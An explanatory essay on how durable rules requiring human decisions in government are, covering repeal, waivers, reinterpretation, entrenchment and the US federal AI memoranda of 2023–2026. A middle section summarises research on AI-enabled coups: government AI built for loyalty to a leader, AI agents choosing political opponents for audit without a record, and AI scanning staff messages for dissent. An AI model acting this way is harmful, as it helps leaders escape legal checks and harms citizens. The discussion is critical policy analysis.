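# The durability of legal requirements for human decisions in government

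## What human-decision requirements are and how they can be lost

A human-decision requirement is a legal rule that a human being must make, approve or review a given government decision. Many such rules predate computers, and their drafters wrote "the officer" or "the judge" without considering that anything but a person might do the job. Legislators wrote others more recently because public offices had begun to let software assess taxes, pay benefits and choose people to investigate. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range of decisions that software can make. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out several risks for a government department. In one, an AI agent, a program that carries out whole tasks on its own, refuses a benefit or cancels a licence on grounds the statute does not support, and the department cannot show that any officer made the decision.

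A legal requirement for human decisions is only as valuable as it is durable. Durability means how hard the requirement is to remove or empty, measured by who must agree to the change and by how long comparable rules have lasted. A government can remove a requirement by repealing it, or empty it by leaving the text in place and no longer doing what it requires.

### Three kinds of rule

Some rules name the person who must decide. Section 6751(b) of the US tax code, which Congress added in 1998, bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from assessing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who proposed it has "personally approved" it in writing. The section exempts a few common penalties, such as those for filing late. It also exempts any penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means" (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024), a phrase that has caused a good deal of trouble.

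Other rules allow automated decisions but give the affected person a right to bring in a human afterwards. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, a person subject to certain wholly automated decisions may obtain human intervention and contest the result. The citizen has to know that the decision was automated and has to ask for a human.

Human oversight rules require that people be able to monitor, interpret, override or stop an AI system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, obliges the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Such a rule is weaker than one requiring a person to make the decision, because an overseer can satisfy it by watching the system's decisions without stopping any of them.

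### The instruments

The instrument is the legal form a rule takes, and it largely settles who may change the rule later.

- A founding assembly or a vote of the people adopts a constitution, and in most countries only a special procedure, harder than ordinary lawmaking, can alter it.
- A legislature passes a statute. The EU's "regulations" belong here despite their name, because the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopt them as legislation.
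- A ministry or agency issues a regulation, under a power that a statute gives it.
- A president issues an executive order, which Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a primer from the research service of the US Congress, describes as a written instrument for directing policy.
- A president, or a senior office acting for the president, sends a memorandum to agencies.
- The head of a department issues an internal directive to the department's own staff.

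The distinctions between types of U.S. presidential directive are slight. Good Authority, a politics site, counts more than 20 types, and a president is generally free to choose among them, according to the Congressional Research Service primer. The choice can determine whether the government prints the text in the Federal Register, its official daily record, and so may determine whether the public ever sees it.

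### Ways of losing a rule

In a hypothetical country, one sentence of the disability law says that "no disability benefit may be ended without an officer's decision". A minister runs the agency that pays the benefits, and both minister and agency would like the work to cost less.

Repeal is the formal removal of the rule. Once the legislature strikes it out, a computer program may end payments by itself. Repeal of an executive order is usually called revocation or rescission, and it can be very quick. The first President Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* recounts that President Clinton reversed that order in February 1993, the second President Bush reversed Clinton's in February 2001, and President Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009, each within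 weeks of taking office. Repeal at least happens in the open, because somebody has to sign it or vote for it.

A legislature can amend a human-decision requirement without repealing it. It might, for example, add the words "or by a computer under an officer's control". The United Kingdom's Social Security Act 1998 did something similar by allowing a computer to make a benefit decision so long as an officer is responsible for operating the computer. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, interprets the provision as presuming human responsibility for the machine, which is much weaker than human responsibility for the decision. Australia's social security law has a similar section, included on the Services Australia list, that lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. An amendment can also narrow the requirement, for instance by requiring an officer's decision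 only for benefits above a certain sum.

Delay leaves a requirement's text in place but postpones the date it takes effect. For example, Parliament could pass the disability rule to take effect in two years, then pass a short bill in the second year that extends the wait to four. The protection would remain in the published law, but a claimant who lost a benefit in year three could not use it.

A waiver is permission, granted under the rule itself, not to follow it in a given case. For example, a law might require an officer to decide benefits claims but let the minister waive that requirement when a backlog threatens prompt payment. The drafters may have a flood or a strike in mind, but many benefits agencies normally have backlogs, so the minister could legally waive the rule for every claim and renew the waiver each year. The damage such a clause does depends on who grants the waiver,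 how long it lasts, and whether anyone outside the agency learns of it.

Reinterpretation changes what people take a requirement's words to mean. The agency's lawyers might advise that an officer "decides" when she approves the program's criteria, or that a benefit the program has "suspended" has not "ended". The tax-penalty rule went through something like this. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *IRS Administrative Policy and Recent Litigation Weaken Supervisory Approval Requirement for Penalties*, the IRS took the exemption for electronically calculated penalties to cover every penalty produced by its Automated Under Reporter program, which compares tax returns with the income that employers and banks have reported. These included negligence penalties. The program treated taxpayers as negligent if they left such income off their returns two years in a row. The law excuses anyone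 who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, which depends on the person's circumstances, but under this reading nobody at the IRS looked at those circumstances until the taxpayer objected. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the IRS who speaks for taxpayers, argued that a supervisor should review every such penalty and asked Congress to require it.

Non-enforcement means that a rule stays in force but the officials responsible for applying it do not act on breaches. For example, a computer program might end people's benefits without a human decision, and the inspectorate might open no case when claimants complain. US courts rarely intervene when officials fail to act. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) explains that the Supreme Court presumes that courts cannot review a decision not to enforce, because agencies have to ration their resources. The leading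 case, *Heckler v. Chaney*, concerned an agency that declined to act against other people. The law treats an agency that ignores its own duty differently, and in that situation the claimant's ability to sue matters more than enforcement by an inspectorate.

In nominal compliance, a human signs or is present, as the rule demands, but exercises no judgment. An officer in the disability agency clicks "approve" on four hundred terminations a day, roughly one a minute, and every file carries the officer's name. A similar problem reached the US Tax Court in 2016 in *Graev*, a dispute over a charitable deduction. A supervisor had approved one penalty, and IRS lawyers had then added an alternative one that no supervisor had seen. The majority held that it was too early to call this a breach, because approval could come at any time before the assessment. The dissenters pointed out that by then the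 court would have fixed the amount, and the supervisor could no longer say no. A federal appeals court agreed with the dissenters in another case, *Chai*, and required approval before the IRS formally notifies the taxpayer of the penalty or asserts it in court. The Tax Court partly overruled *Graev* in 2017, according to The Tax Adviser. Litigation can therefore restore a rule as well as weaken it, if taxpayers have money at stake and a court will hear them. The supervisor still has to produce only a minimal record, since the federal regulation, in the version that CustomsMobile carried in August 2026, accepts any writing meant as approval, with no signature or set form of words.

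Staff shortages push agencies the same way, even when no one wants to evade a rule. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cutbacks. He was talking about AI tools in general, not decisions on people's claims, and he wanted tight limits on what the tools could access. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event wanted people kept in the loop. Neither statement binds a department, nor does the assurance from Department of Veterans Affairs officials reported in July 2026 in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026). An official's promise about staffing is not a legal instrument, so the next official can abandon it without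 revoking it.

### Staff as a check on the leadership

Repealing, amending or delaying a statute requires the legislature. But in the disability case, the agency and its minister can weaken the requirement on their own by granting waivers, writing the guidance on what "decision" means, choosing which breaches to pursue and setting the officers' workload. Unlike most laws, which the government enforces against others, a human-decision requirement binds the government itself. Durability matters most here because the party with the strongest reason to be rid of the rule also administers it.

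The second reason is that an officer can refuse an order, stall it, or tell a journalist about it. A careful officer may also catch an error in a claimant's file, but a good program might catch it too, perhaps more often.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the fullest account of what would follow from losing the human check on power. It observes that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. This spreads power around, and the report argues that these people's reluctance to carry out unlawful or unethical orders has been a crucial check throughout history. Sufficiently advanced AI would make it feasible to replace them with systems loyal to one person or a small group. In one of the report's scenarios,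 a popular president orders AI into the whole executive branch, tells the developers to put presidential directives first and include only minimal legal checks, and continues despite press outcry and resignations.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not think this would happen by default, because they expect heavy pressure for government systems to follow the law as well as the leadership. They worry that this pressure could fail for three reasons: leaders want loyal systems and have the authority to push for them; it is hard to specify what a system should do when the law is unclear or authorities conflict; and emergencies cut scrutiny short. They also concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they recommend, but they think a leader could not remove those that need someone else's consent to undo.

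*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that ordinary federal employees have reasons to resist unlawful orders. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute those who complied, and employees have moral and political commitments of their own. They also expose misconduct they cannot stop. The My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib all came to light because somebody spoke up. An AI system has none of these motives unless someone builds them in, and its developers will design it to keep government secrets. The paper is more pessimistic on this point than Davidson and his colleagues, saying there is every reason to assume that developers will optimise government AI for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. It adds that such systems may act too fast for a court to halt them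 in time, and may leave citizens unsure which official, if any, was responsible.

Human soldiers committed the killings at My Lai and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, and other people exposed them. The historical record is therefore better evidence that staff reveal wrongdoing than that they refuse to take part in it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) takes up the question of refusal. Its central point is that nobody can punish an AI agent, so the threat of prosecution, which does restrain human subordinates, would not restrain it. In its example, which is close to everyday administration, AI agents at the IRS could pick political opponents for audit and leave no record of a conscious choice for a court to examine.

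This kind of friction also obstructs lawful orders. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, describes career officials who delay directives, misread guidance or quietly resist, and an elected president with a lawful programme meets the same treatment. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, call the civil service "ballast" and accept that AI could in theory let new leaders carry out the voters' wishes swiftly. They still fear such a system, because whoever holds office could redirect an automated welfare programme towards one group and against another with a single change to its instructions. Readers who see the bureaucracy mainly as an obstacle to elected government will find this argument less persuasive, and may see a durable human-decision requirement as protecting that obstacle.

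Having a person make the decision does not guarantee the check either. Rozenshtein writes that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email about their future. He points out that the same technique would work on every message they send and could identify dissent. Officers who know that software is scanning their messages for disloyalty may still sign each benefit decision, as the rule requires, but never refuse to sign one.

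It is unclear how soon any of this could happen. *AI-Enabled Coups* concerns systems that surpass top human experts, whereas Rozenshtein argues that today's tools are enough for much of what he fears. Adoption is uneven. In November 2026, Amy Gleason, who heads the US DOGE Service, said that employees at the health department and its Medicare agency still did not have AI agents to use at work, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*.

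O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter write that "none of us think that AI should have no role in public administration", and some of them want that role to be expansive. They grant that the human bureaucracy is not a model of efficiency and that AI might fix many of its faults. Rozenshtein expects faster service, better compliance and less bias, and he doubts that statutes requiring a human in the loop would hold up against an unwilling president. A program that correctly decides a disability claim in a day would be a large gain for a claimant who has waited a year for payment, and requiring an officer to approve every grant would take that gain away. The invented rule applies only when the agency ends a benefit, so the agency can automate approvals while a person still makes the decisions where an unlawful instruction would do the most harm.

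## Finding who can change the rule and how many must agree

In the disability case, the minister and the agency can deprive the rule of practical effect by themselves. Whether they can also repeal it depends on the legal instrument that contains it. An assessor of durability therefore starts by finding that instrument, then works out who adopted it and counts the people or bodies that would have to agree to a repeal.

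A single requirement is often spread across several legal documents. A statute requires supervisors to approve tax penalties, for example, but a Treasury regulation defines what counts as approval. Repealing the requirement takes votes in both chambers of Congress, while loosening the definition takes only a new regulation that the courts will accept as a fair reading of the statute. That part of the taxpayer's protection is therefore only as durable as the regulation, and an assessor should count the Treasury's consent to changing it, not that of Congress.

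### The thresholds

The table gives the consents needed to undo a rule in each of seven forms. The numbers assume that every member votes.

| Instrument | Who must agree | Numbers | Easier routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | The president | One signature | None needed |
| US regulation | The agency that issued it | No vote, but public notice, a period for comment, and reasons a court will accept | Some rules on benefits, staff and internal procedure need no notice; Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majorities and a signature |
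| US statute | House, Senate and president | 218 representatives; 60 senators to end debate and 51 to pass; a signature, or 290 and 67 votes over a veto | 51 senators can change the 60-vote practice |
| US constitutional amendment | House, Senate and states | 290 representatives, 67 senators and 38 of 50 states | None |
| EU regulation | Commission, Parliament and Council | A Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament, and 15 of 27 governments representing 65% of the EU's population | The Commission can alter details where the regulation gives it that power |
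| UK statute | Commons and Lords | A simple majority in each house; the Lords can delay most bills for about a year | A minister's regulations, where the Act allows them |
| German Basic Law (the constitution) | Bundestag and Bundesrat, the two federal chambers | 420 of 630 members and 46 of 69 votes | None; Article 79(3) puts some principles beyond amendment altogether |

A president can issue or revoke an executive order with one signature and almost no preparation. A 1962 order by President Kennedy requires the White House budget office and the Attorney General to review drafts of new orders, but Richards notes that it sets no consequence for skipping this review, and presidents have issued significant orders without it. Congress can cancel an order that rests on power it delegated to the president, as it did in 1993 with the first President Bush's order setting up a fetal tissue bank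 for research. Such cases are rare, and Richards cites an estimate that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. A president who agrees that an order should go can revoke it without Congress, and otherwise can veto the bill. Congress cannot change or cancel an order that rests on a power the Constitution gives to the president alone.

A regulation is generally much safer from repeal, because the agency must give its reasons and a court can send a poorly reasoned repeal back. But the agency may not have to consult the public before repealing a requirement for a human decision. The US Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters "relating to agency management or personnel" or to benefits from notice and comment, along with rules of internal procedure. A regulation about which employee must sign a benefit decision could fall under either exemption. The US health department promised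 in 1971 to consult the public on its benefit rules anyway, but it withdrew the promise early in 2025. Some statutes, including Medicare's, separately require public consultation, so the assessor has to read the particular law.

Only the Commission may propose repealing an EU regulation, so Parliament and the governments cannot repeal one on their own initiative. The EU's figures don't reflect this protection. Once the Commission proposes a change, Parliament and the governments can move quickly, as they did when they postponed parts of the AI Act. In the Council, at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population can block a proposal.

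Counting consents is misleading if the same people give all of them. George Tsebelis, a political scientist, argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes more stable as more actors must agree and as their preferences move apart. On that view, the UK's two houses count as fewer real consents than the table suggests. A government normally commands a majority in the Commons, the Lords can only delay, and ministers decide which bills get time, so a minister who wants to remove a rule mostly has to persuade colleagues. A US statute is much harder to repeal when the two parties split control of the House, the Senate and the presidency than when one party holds all three.

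### A worked example

Suppose members of the next US Congress want to enact the sentence from the disability law, so that no federal disability benefit may be ended without an officer's decision, and President Trump opposes it. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 midterms. By early December they had 260 House seats, with two Louisiana runoffs still to come, according to The New Republic's *Democrats Still Aren’t Done Winning the Midterm Elections* (2026). They also had 56 Senate seats, counting two independents.

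The House can pass the bill with 42 votes to spare. In the Senate the bill has a majority but is four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. The 60-vote rule is not in the Constitution, as Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, and 51 senators can change the practice by setting a new precedent. Democrats did this for most nominees in 2013, and Republicans did it for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. It is uncertain whether Democrats will do it for legislation. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) describes a caucus in which some senators see the rule as needless obstruction and others want to keep it because it encourages debate and gives the minority some power. Chuck Schumer, whom the caucus kept as leader on 1 December, has not committed himself. Budget bills can pass with 51 votes,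 but they must deal with taxes and spending, and a rule about who signs a decision would probably not qualify.

If the bill passes the Senate, the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes (Stevenson, 2026, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). Democrats are 30 short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Winning both Louisiana runoffs would cut the House gap to 28.

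Congress has overridden 112 of the 2,599 presidential vetoes since 1789, or about 4%, according to congressional records cited in *US midterm elections 2026* (India TV News, 2026). The rate understates what Congress can do, because it counts pocket vetoes, which Congress cannot override because it has already adjourned, and leaves out bills that presidents signed because they expected to be overridden. Congress has overridden Trump once, on a defence bill in 2021. *The new battle for Congress* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Jonathan Lewallen, a scholar of veto threats, who thinks that Trump's threats may become less effective over the next two years and that the administration might let some bills become law without his signature. Philip Wallach, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Newsweek that coalitions large enough to override Trump no longer looked inconceivable. Overriding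 a veto of a rule about benefit decisions would still require 41 Republicans across the two chambers, and the rule would compete for their attention with the cost of living and health care.

Suppose the sentence becomes law, and some years later a different Congress wants to repeal it. A president who dislikes the rule will sign the bill, so the repeal needs only 218 representatives and 60 senators, rather than the 290 and 67 needed to override a veto. A requirement that binds the president is thus harder to enact than to repeal, unless a later president favours it. In that case the rule is very safe, since 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain a veto of the repeal.

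The Senate's practice also protects existing rules, because 41 senators can keep a repeal from reaching a vote. If the Democratic majority abolished the practice to pass the disability rule, the rule would lack that protection, and 51 senators could later help repeal it. Supporters of the requirement would do better to find the four Republicans, if they can.

### How long comparable rules have lasted

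Thresholds show how hard repeal is in principle, and political scientists have measured how often it happens in practice for several kinds of legal instrument.

The best data are on executive orders. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how the risk of death changes over time, to study the risk of revocation. She explained an order's longevity partly by fixed features of the order and partly by the political climate it later faced. She predicted, among other things, that orders signed while the president's party controlled Congress would be revoked sooner, since presidents facing a hostile Congress tend to write more moderate orders.

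Later researchers repeated her main tests and extended the data to nearly 6,500 orders, ending in January 2021. About three-quarters of the orders had never been revoked, even though a president can revoke an order alone. This is partly because most orders are uncontroversial. Excluding purely ceremonial orders, the risk that an order would be revoked during the next presidential term was about 11%. That risk was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher for orders signed under one-party government than for those signed under divided government. The researchers used this simple measure because the results of survival models varied considerably with small changes in setup. Precise estimates of an executive order's life expectancy may therefore be unreliable.

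The extended study also separated orders that release, move or assign government property or staff, as when a president sells land or sends in troops, from orders that tell agencies how to do their work. Later presidents revoked 21% of the first group and 30% of the second, and the gap persisted after the researchers allowed for political conditions. The sorting was rough because text-matching software classified 63% of the orders without anyone reading them, though human coders agreed with each other 89% of the time.

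An order that requires officers to make benefit decisions would fall among the more fragile 30%, because it prescribes a procedure and transfers nothing that a successor would struggle to get back. Many human-decision requirements concern social welfare, and the researchers found no orders on that subject in the property-and-staff group. The 30% figure is not a forecast for any single order, since it pools orders that have stood for eighty years with others signed a few months before the data ended.

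When an agency dismisses its claims officers and replaces them with software, it loses their experience, and a later president cannot recover it just by restoring the rule. The removal of a human-decision requirement may therefore last longer than the requirement did. No study has tested this for automation, but something similar happened with surplus military equipment. In 2015 President Obama recalled certain armoured vehicles and grenade launchers from police forces. The Defense Department scrapped much of the equipment, and in Michigan the National Guard used recalled vehicles for target practice. When President Trump revoked the order in 2017, little changed because the vehicles no longer existed.

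That case also shows how little we can learn from counting revocations, since a revoked order may have lasting effects. An order may also stay in force without ever having had any effect. In January 2009 Obama ordered the closure of the prison at Guantánamo Bay within a year. He never managed to close it, but the order would have counted as unrevoked for the rest of his presidency. The counts also don't show whether agencies have waived an order in every case, reinterpreted it or ignored it. They usually leave out memoranda and internal directives, which can carry the same instructions, and they give a trivial order the same weight as an important one.

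An order's past survival is limited evidence that it will last. An order that President Johnson signed in 1965, requiring federal contractors to give equal opportunity in employment, lasted through ten later presidencies, six of them Republican counting Trump's first, before Trump revoked it in January 2025. On his first day back in office, he had cancelled 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda in one document, including the order on AI. The extended dataset ends four years too early to include these revocations.

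Statutes are harder to count, because Congress often amends important laws but seldom repeals them. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan therefore studied how long major US laws last before Congress significantly changes them (*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, 2008). They argued that this depends partly on conditions when the law passes. A law that divided the chambers is more open to later revision, because a modest shift in seats can produce a majority against it. Complex laws are also more vulnerable, since nobody can foresee all their effects. Both points favour a requirement that can be stated in one sentence and that members of both parties voted for. A human-decision requirement placed in a long technical act on AI would have neither advantage.

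In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied spending programmes rather than laws and found that a programme's fate depends heavily on how much the party make-up of later Congresses differs from that of the Congress that created it. An assessor can apply this without statistics by asking which party passed the rule and whether that party is likely to lose power soon.

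In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that half are replaced within 19 years. The survivors tended to be easier to amend, more detailed, and the work of a wider range of groups. Politicians who cannot adjust a constitution may be tempted to replace it or go round it, so a higher threshold for amendment may not always make it last longer, though drafters often assume it does.

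The 19-year figure covers dictatorships and countries emerging from coups as well as stable democracies, so it is weak evidence about the German Basic Law, which dates from 1949. It also doesn't measure how long a single clause lasts, because a clause can survive into the next constitution or be removed by amendment while the constitution stays in force.

Comparing the figures directly would mislead a drafter by making executive orders look more durable than constitutions. Presidents leave thousands of obscure orders alone, while people who seize power often want a new constitution. A requirement that slows down an agency or restrains its leaders is better compared with other rules that governments had a motive to remove.

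### Whether a legislature can bind its successors

A drafter who finds a simple majority too weak might try to write a higher threshold into the statute, a practice lawyers call entrenchment. For example, the disability law could bar any later Act from repealing it unless two-thirds of each chamber agree.

The orthodox view in both Britain and the United States is that a clause limiting later legislatures has no effect. In British theory, Parliament can make or unmake any law, so it cannot limit a later Parliament. The Court of Appeal applied this in 1934 in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health*, a dispute over compensation for slum clearance, and held that a later Act prevails over an earlier one even when the earlier one tries to prevent it. The US Supreme Court has stated the same principle since *Fletcher v. Peck* in 1810. Its most recent plain statement was in *Dorsey v. United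 States* in 2012, where it said that a later Congress remains free to repeal an earlier statute or exempt itself from it.

*Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), by Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, argues against the orthodox view that Congress should be able to entrench a statute, subject to the limits that apply to any law. Posner and Vermeule contend that nothing in the text of the US Constitution forbids entrenchment, and that the usual objections would also rule out practices that are widely accepted. Legislatures already constrain their successors by borrowing money, signing long contracts, building dams and creating agencies that acquire loyal supporters. A future majority may find it much harder to undo a dam than to win a two-thirds vote. If those constraints are acceptable, they argue, it is hard to see why a constraint becomes intolerable when the legislature states it openly. Entrenchment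 is also useful because a government that can bind itself can make credible promises.

*Fletcher v. Peck* itself gives them some support. The Georgia legislature had sold a vast tract of land in a deal involving widespread bribery, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. Chief Justice Marshall accepted the general principle that one legislature cannot reduce the powers of another, but held that Georgia could not take the land back from later buyers. The first legislature had therefore bound the second by completing a transaction.

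John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003) that the Constitution gives each Congress the full power to legislate, and that no earlier Congress can take any of it away. On this view, the cost of removing a dam differs from a legal bar on voting to remove it, because a later majority remains free to pay the cost. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport objected more specifically in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003) that a bare majority that requires two-thirds for repeal gives itself more power than it allows its opponents. They would accept an entrenched rule only if passing it required the same supermajority as repealing it, as is roughly the case for constitutional amendments.

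That objection to majority entrenchment seems decisive to me on grounds of fairness, and supporters of human decisions also have a practical reason to accept it. If a legislature could use 51% of the votes to lock in a requirement for human officers, it could also lock in a requirement that software decide.

Courts have had few chances to settle the argument, because politicians usually bypass such clauses without going to court. The UK's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required the votes of two-thirds of all MPs, or 434, to call an early election, unless the government lost a vote of confidence. On 28 October 2019 Boris Johnson's government won a vote for an early election by 299 to 70, but fell short of 434. The next day the Commons passed a one-off bill for a December election, which needed only a simple majority. The 2011 Act contained nothing to prevent this, and the case is a fair example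 of how an ordinary majority can bypass a supermajority rule in an ordinary statute.

In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a board to restrain the growth of Medicare spending. The act also set a procedure for abolishing the board, which required a vote of three-fifths of all members in each chamber and had a 2017 deadline. Congress let the deadline pass, then abolished the board in an ordinary budget act in February 2018. The House passed that act by 240 votes to 186, short of the 261 votes needed for three-fifths. This was a weak test of the three-fifths requirement, since no president had ever appointed anyone to the board and nobody had much reason to defend it in court.

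Entrenchment works where a higher law backs it. In 1930 the parliament of New South Wales tried to abolish its upper house without the referendum that an earlier Act required. The courts stopped it in *Trethowan*, relying on a British statute of 1865 that obliged colonial legislatures to follow the procedure their own laws set for such changes. A US state or a German *Land* can likewise entrench a rule by putting it into its constitution. A national legislature has no such support if the only law above it is a constitution that does not address the point.

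A milder clause requires only that any later repeal be explicit. The US Administrative Procedure Act contains one, and an English court held in *Thoburn* in 2002 that certain constitutional statutes have this protection even without a clause. Such a clause would make it harder for a few words in an unrelated budget bill to implicitly repeal a human-decision requirement, and it would force somebody to propose the repeal by name. It would not stop a legislature determined to repeal the requirement.

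### Why paper limits hold at all

Constitutions face the same difficulty at a higher level. A two-thirds rule is also only words, and the people it restrains command the police, the army and the treasury. Daryl Levinson's *Parchment and Politics* (2011) asks why powerful people obey such limits when breaking them would serve their immediate interests. Courts are not a sufficient explanation, because judges have no troops and we would still have to explain why officials obey them.

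His answer draws on several mechanisms from political science. When a rule is settled, citizens and officials know what counts as a breach and can resist it together. People also build careers and plans around an institution, which gives them a stake in keeping it. And parties that alternate in power may respect a limit today because they expect to need it when they lose. None of these mechanisms requires the rule to be in a constitution, so an ordinary statute or even an unwritten practice can become as hard to dislodge as a constitutional clause, and a clause that lacks such support can fail.

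The Senate's 60-vote practice fits this account well. Any majority of 51 could have ended it for legislation at any time, but each has kept it through several changes of party control. Some of that restraint surely reflects the expectation of being in the minority again. That expectation did not stop majorities from making exceptions for nominees, and some senators no longer find it persuasive, as shown by Van Hollen's challenge to Schumer, which was partly about ending the practice.

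Officers whose jobs depend on a human-decision requirement have a direct interest in defending it, as do claimants' organisations and the lawyers who bring appeals. People can coordinate against a breach more easily when the rule's wording makes the breach obvious. If the rule says that an officer must decide before a payment stops, a claimant whose payment stopped without a decision can recognise the breach, and so can a journalist or a member of the opposition. If it calls for "appropriate human involvement", each of them may read it differently, and an agency can depart from it gradually without giving anyone a clear moment to object.

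## Executive orders and memoranda: the US rules on federal AI from 2023 to 2026

Between October 2023 and April 2025, two US presidents made, cancelled and remade the rules on how federal agencies may use AI. They did this entirely through executive orders and memoranda, without a vote in Congress. The rules included a promise of human review for people harmed by an AI system's decision, and a president could have ended that promise at any time without anyone else's approval.

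### From one order to the next

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it concerned AI in the wider economy, but section 10 covered the government's own use. That section required the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue guidance to agencies, according to Federal Budget IQ's *OMB Imposes Comprehensive AI Use, Procurement, and Risk Management Requirements*. OMB is the president's budget office and also sets many of the rules for how agencies operate. The guidance had to include minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, among them human consideration of adverse decisions. OMB took the full 150 days it was allowed.

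The result was OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10. It gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the systems concerned.

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | |
| 28 March 2024 | OMB issues M-24-10 | 150 |
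| 1 December 2024 | M-24-10's deadline for adopting the minimum practices | 248 |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Order 14110 by signing Order 14148 | 50 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Order 14179, which tells OMB to revise M-24-10 | 3 |
| 3 April 2025 | OMB replaces M-24-10 with M-25-21 | 70 |
| 3 April 2026 | M-25-21's deadline for adopting the minimum practices | 365 |

Biden's executive order on AI lasted 448 days. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it in one line, as the 59th of 78 items. The opening section criticises diversity programmes, open borders, climate policy and inflation, but gives no reason that concerns AI, and a president does not have to give one.

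M-24-10 remained in force for 73 days after Trump revoked the order. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation cancelled the order without dealing with what agencies had done under it, although Trump did tell two White House officials to review everything done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The memorandum also rested on two statutes, so it had a legal footing without the order.

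On Trump's third day in office, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 to fit a new policy of keeping the United States dominant in AI. It also told officials to look for other actions under Biden's order that might obstruct that policy, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them. Agencies that could not do this at once were to provide "all available exemptions" in the meantime. M-24-10 had such an exemption, a waiver clause. An incoming administration can therefore use a rule's own waivers to suspend it before anyone has drafted a replacement.

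Congress received formal notice of the revocation because Biden's order had also amended a 2015 order declaring a national emergency over cyberattacks, and the emergency-powers laws require presidents to report to Congress. Trump's letter to the Speaker, printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), is dated 17 March 2025, 56 days after the revocation. Trump wrote that the cyber emergency remained in effect and did not mention the protections for people affected by government AI.

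OMB issued the replacement on 3 April, ten days late. The new memorandum gave agencies another 365 days to put minimum practices in place. The first deadline had passed in December 2024, so agencies had already been fully required to comply for 123 days. The replacement therefore delayed the requirement by sixteen months, even for the practices that OMB kept.

### What OMB kept, weakened and dropped

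OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced M-24-10. Both memoranda cover AI systems whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects on people. M-24-10 divided these systems into those that affect rights and those that affect safety, while M-25-21 calls them all "high-impact". M-25-21's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes ending a benefit, screening an asylum claim and predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend.

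Both memoranda require human oversight and a right to human review afterwards, but neither requires a person to make any particular decision. They differ in how firmly OMB stated these requirements.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions AI may not take alone | Agencies must identify them | Agencies must ensure oversight "suitable" for the use | Weakened |
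| A fail-safe to limit harm | Required when a person cannot step in at once | Required when practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices | Weakened |
| Human review on appeal | Where practicable, for AI that affects rights; if impossible, some other form of human oversight | When appropriate, for all high-impact AI; no substitute required | Kept, with wider scope and looser terms |
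| Choosing a human over the AI | Where practicable, except in fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigations | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped |
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required, within the limits of other law | No such duty | Dropped |
| Staff training | Must address "automation bias", the habit of trusting the machine too much | Must cover interpreting the output and managing risks | Weakened |
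| Trials on the public | Covered | Exempt if limited in scale and duration | New exemption |

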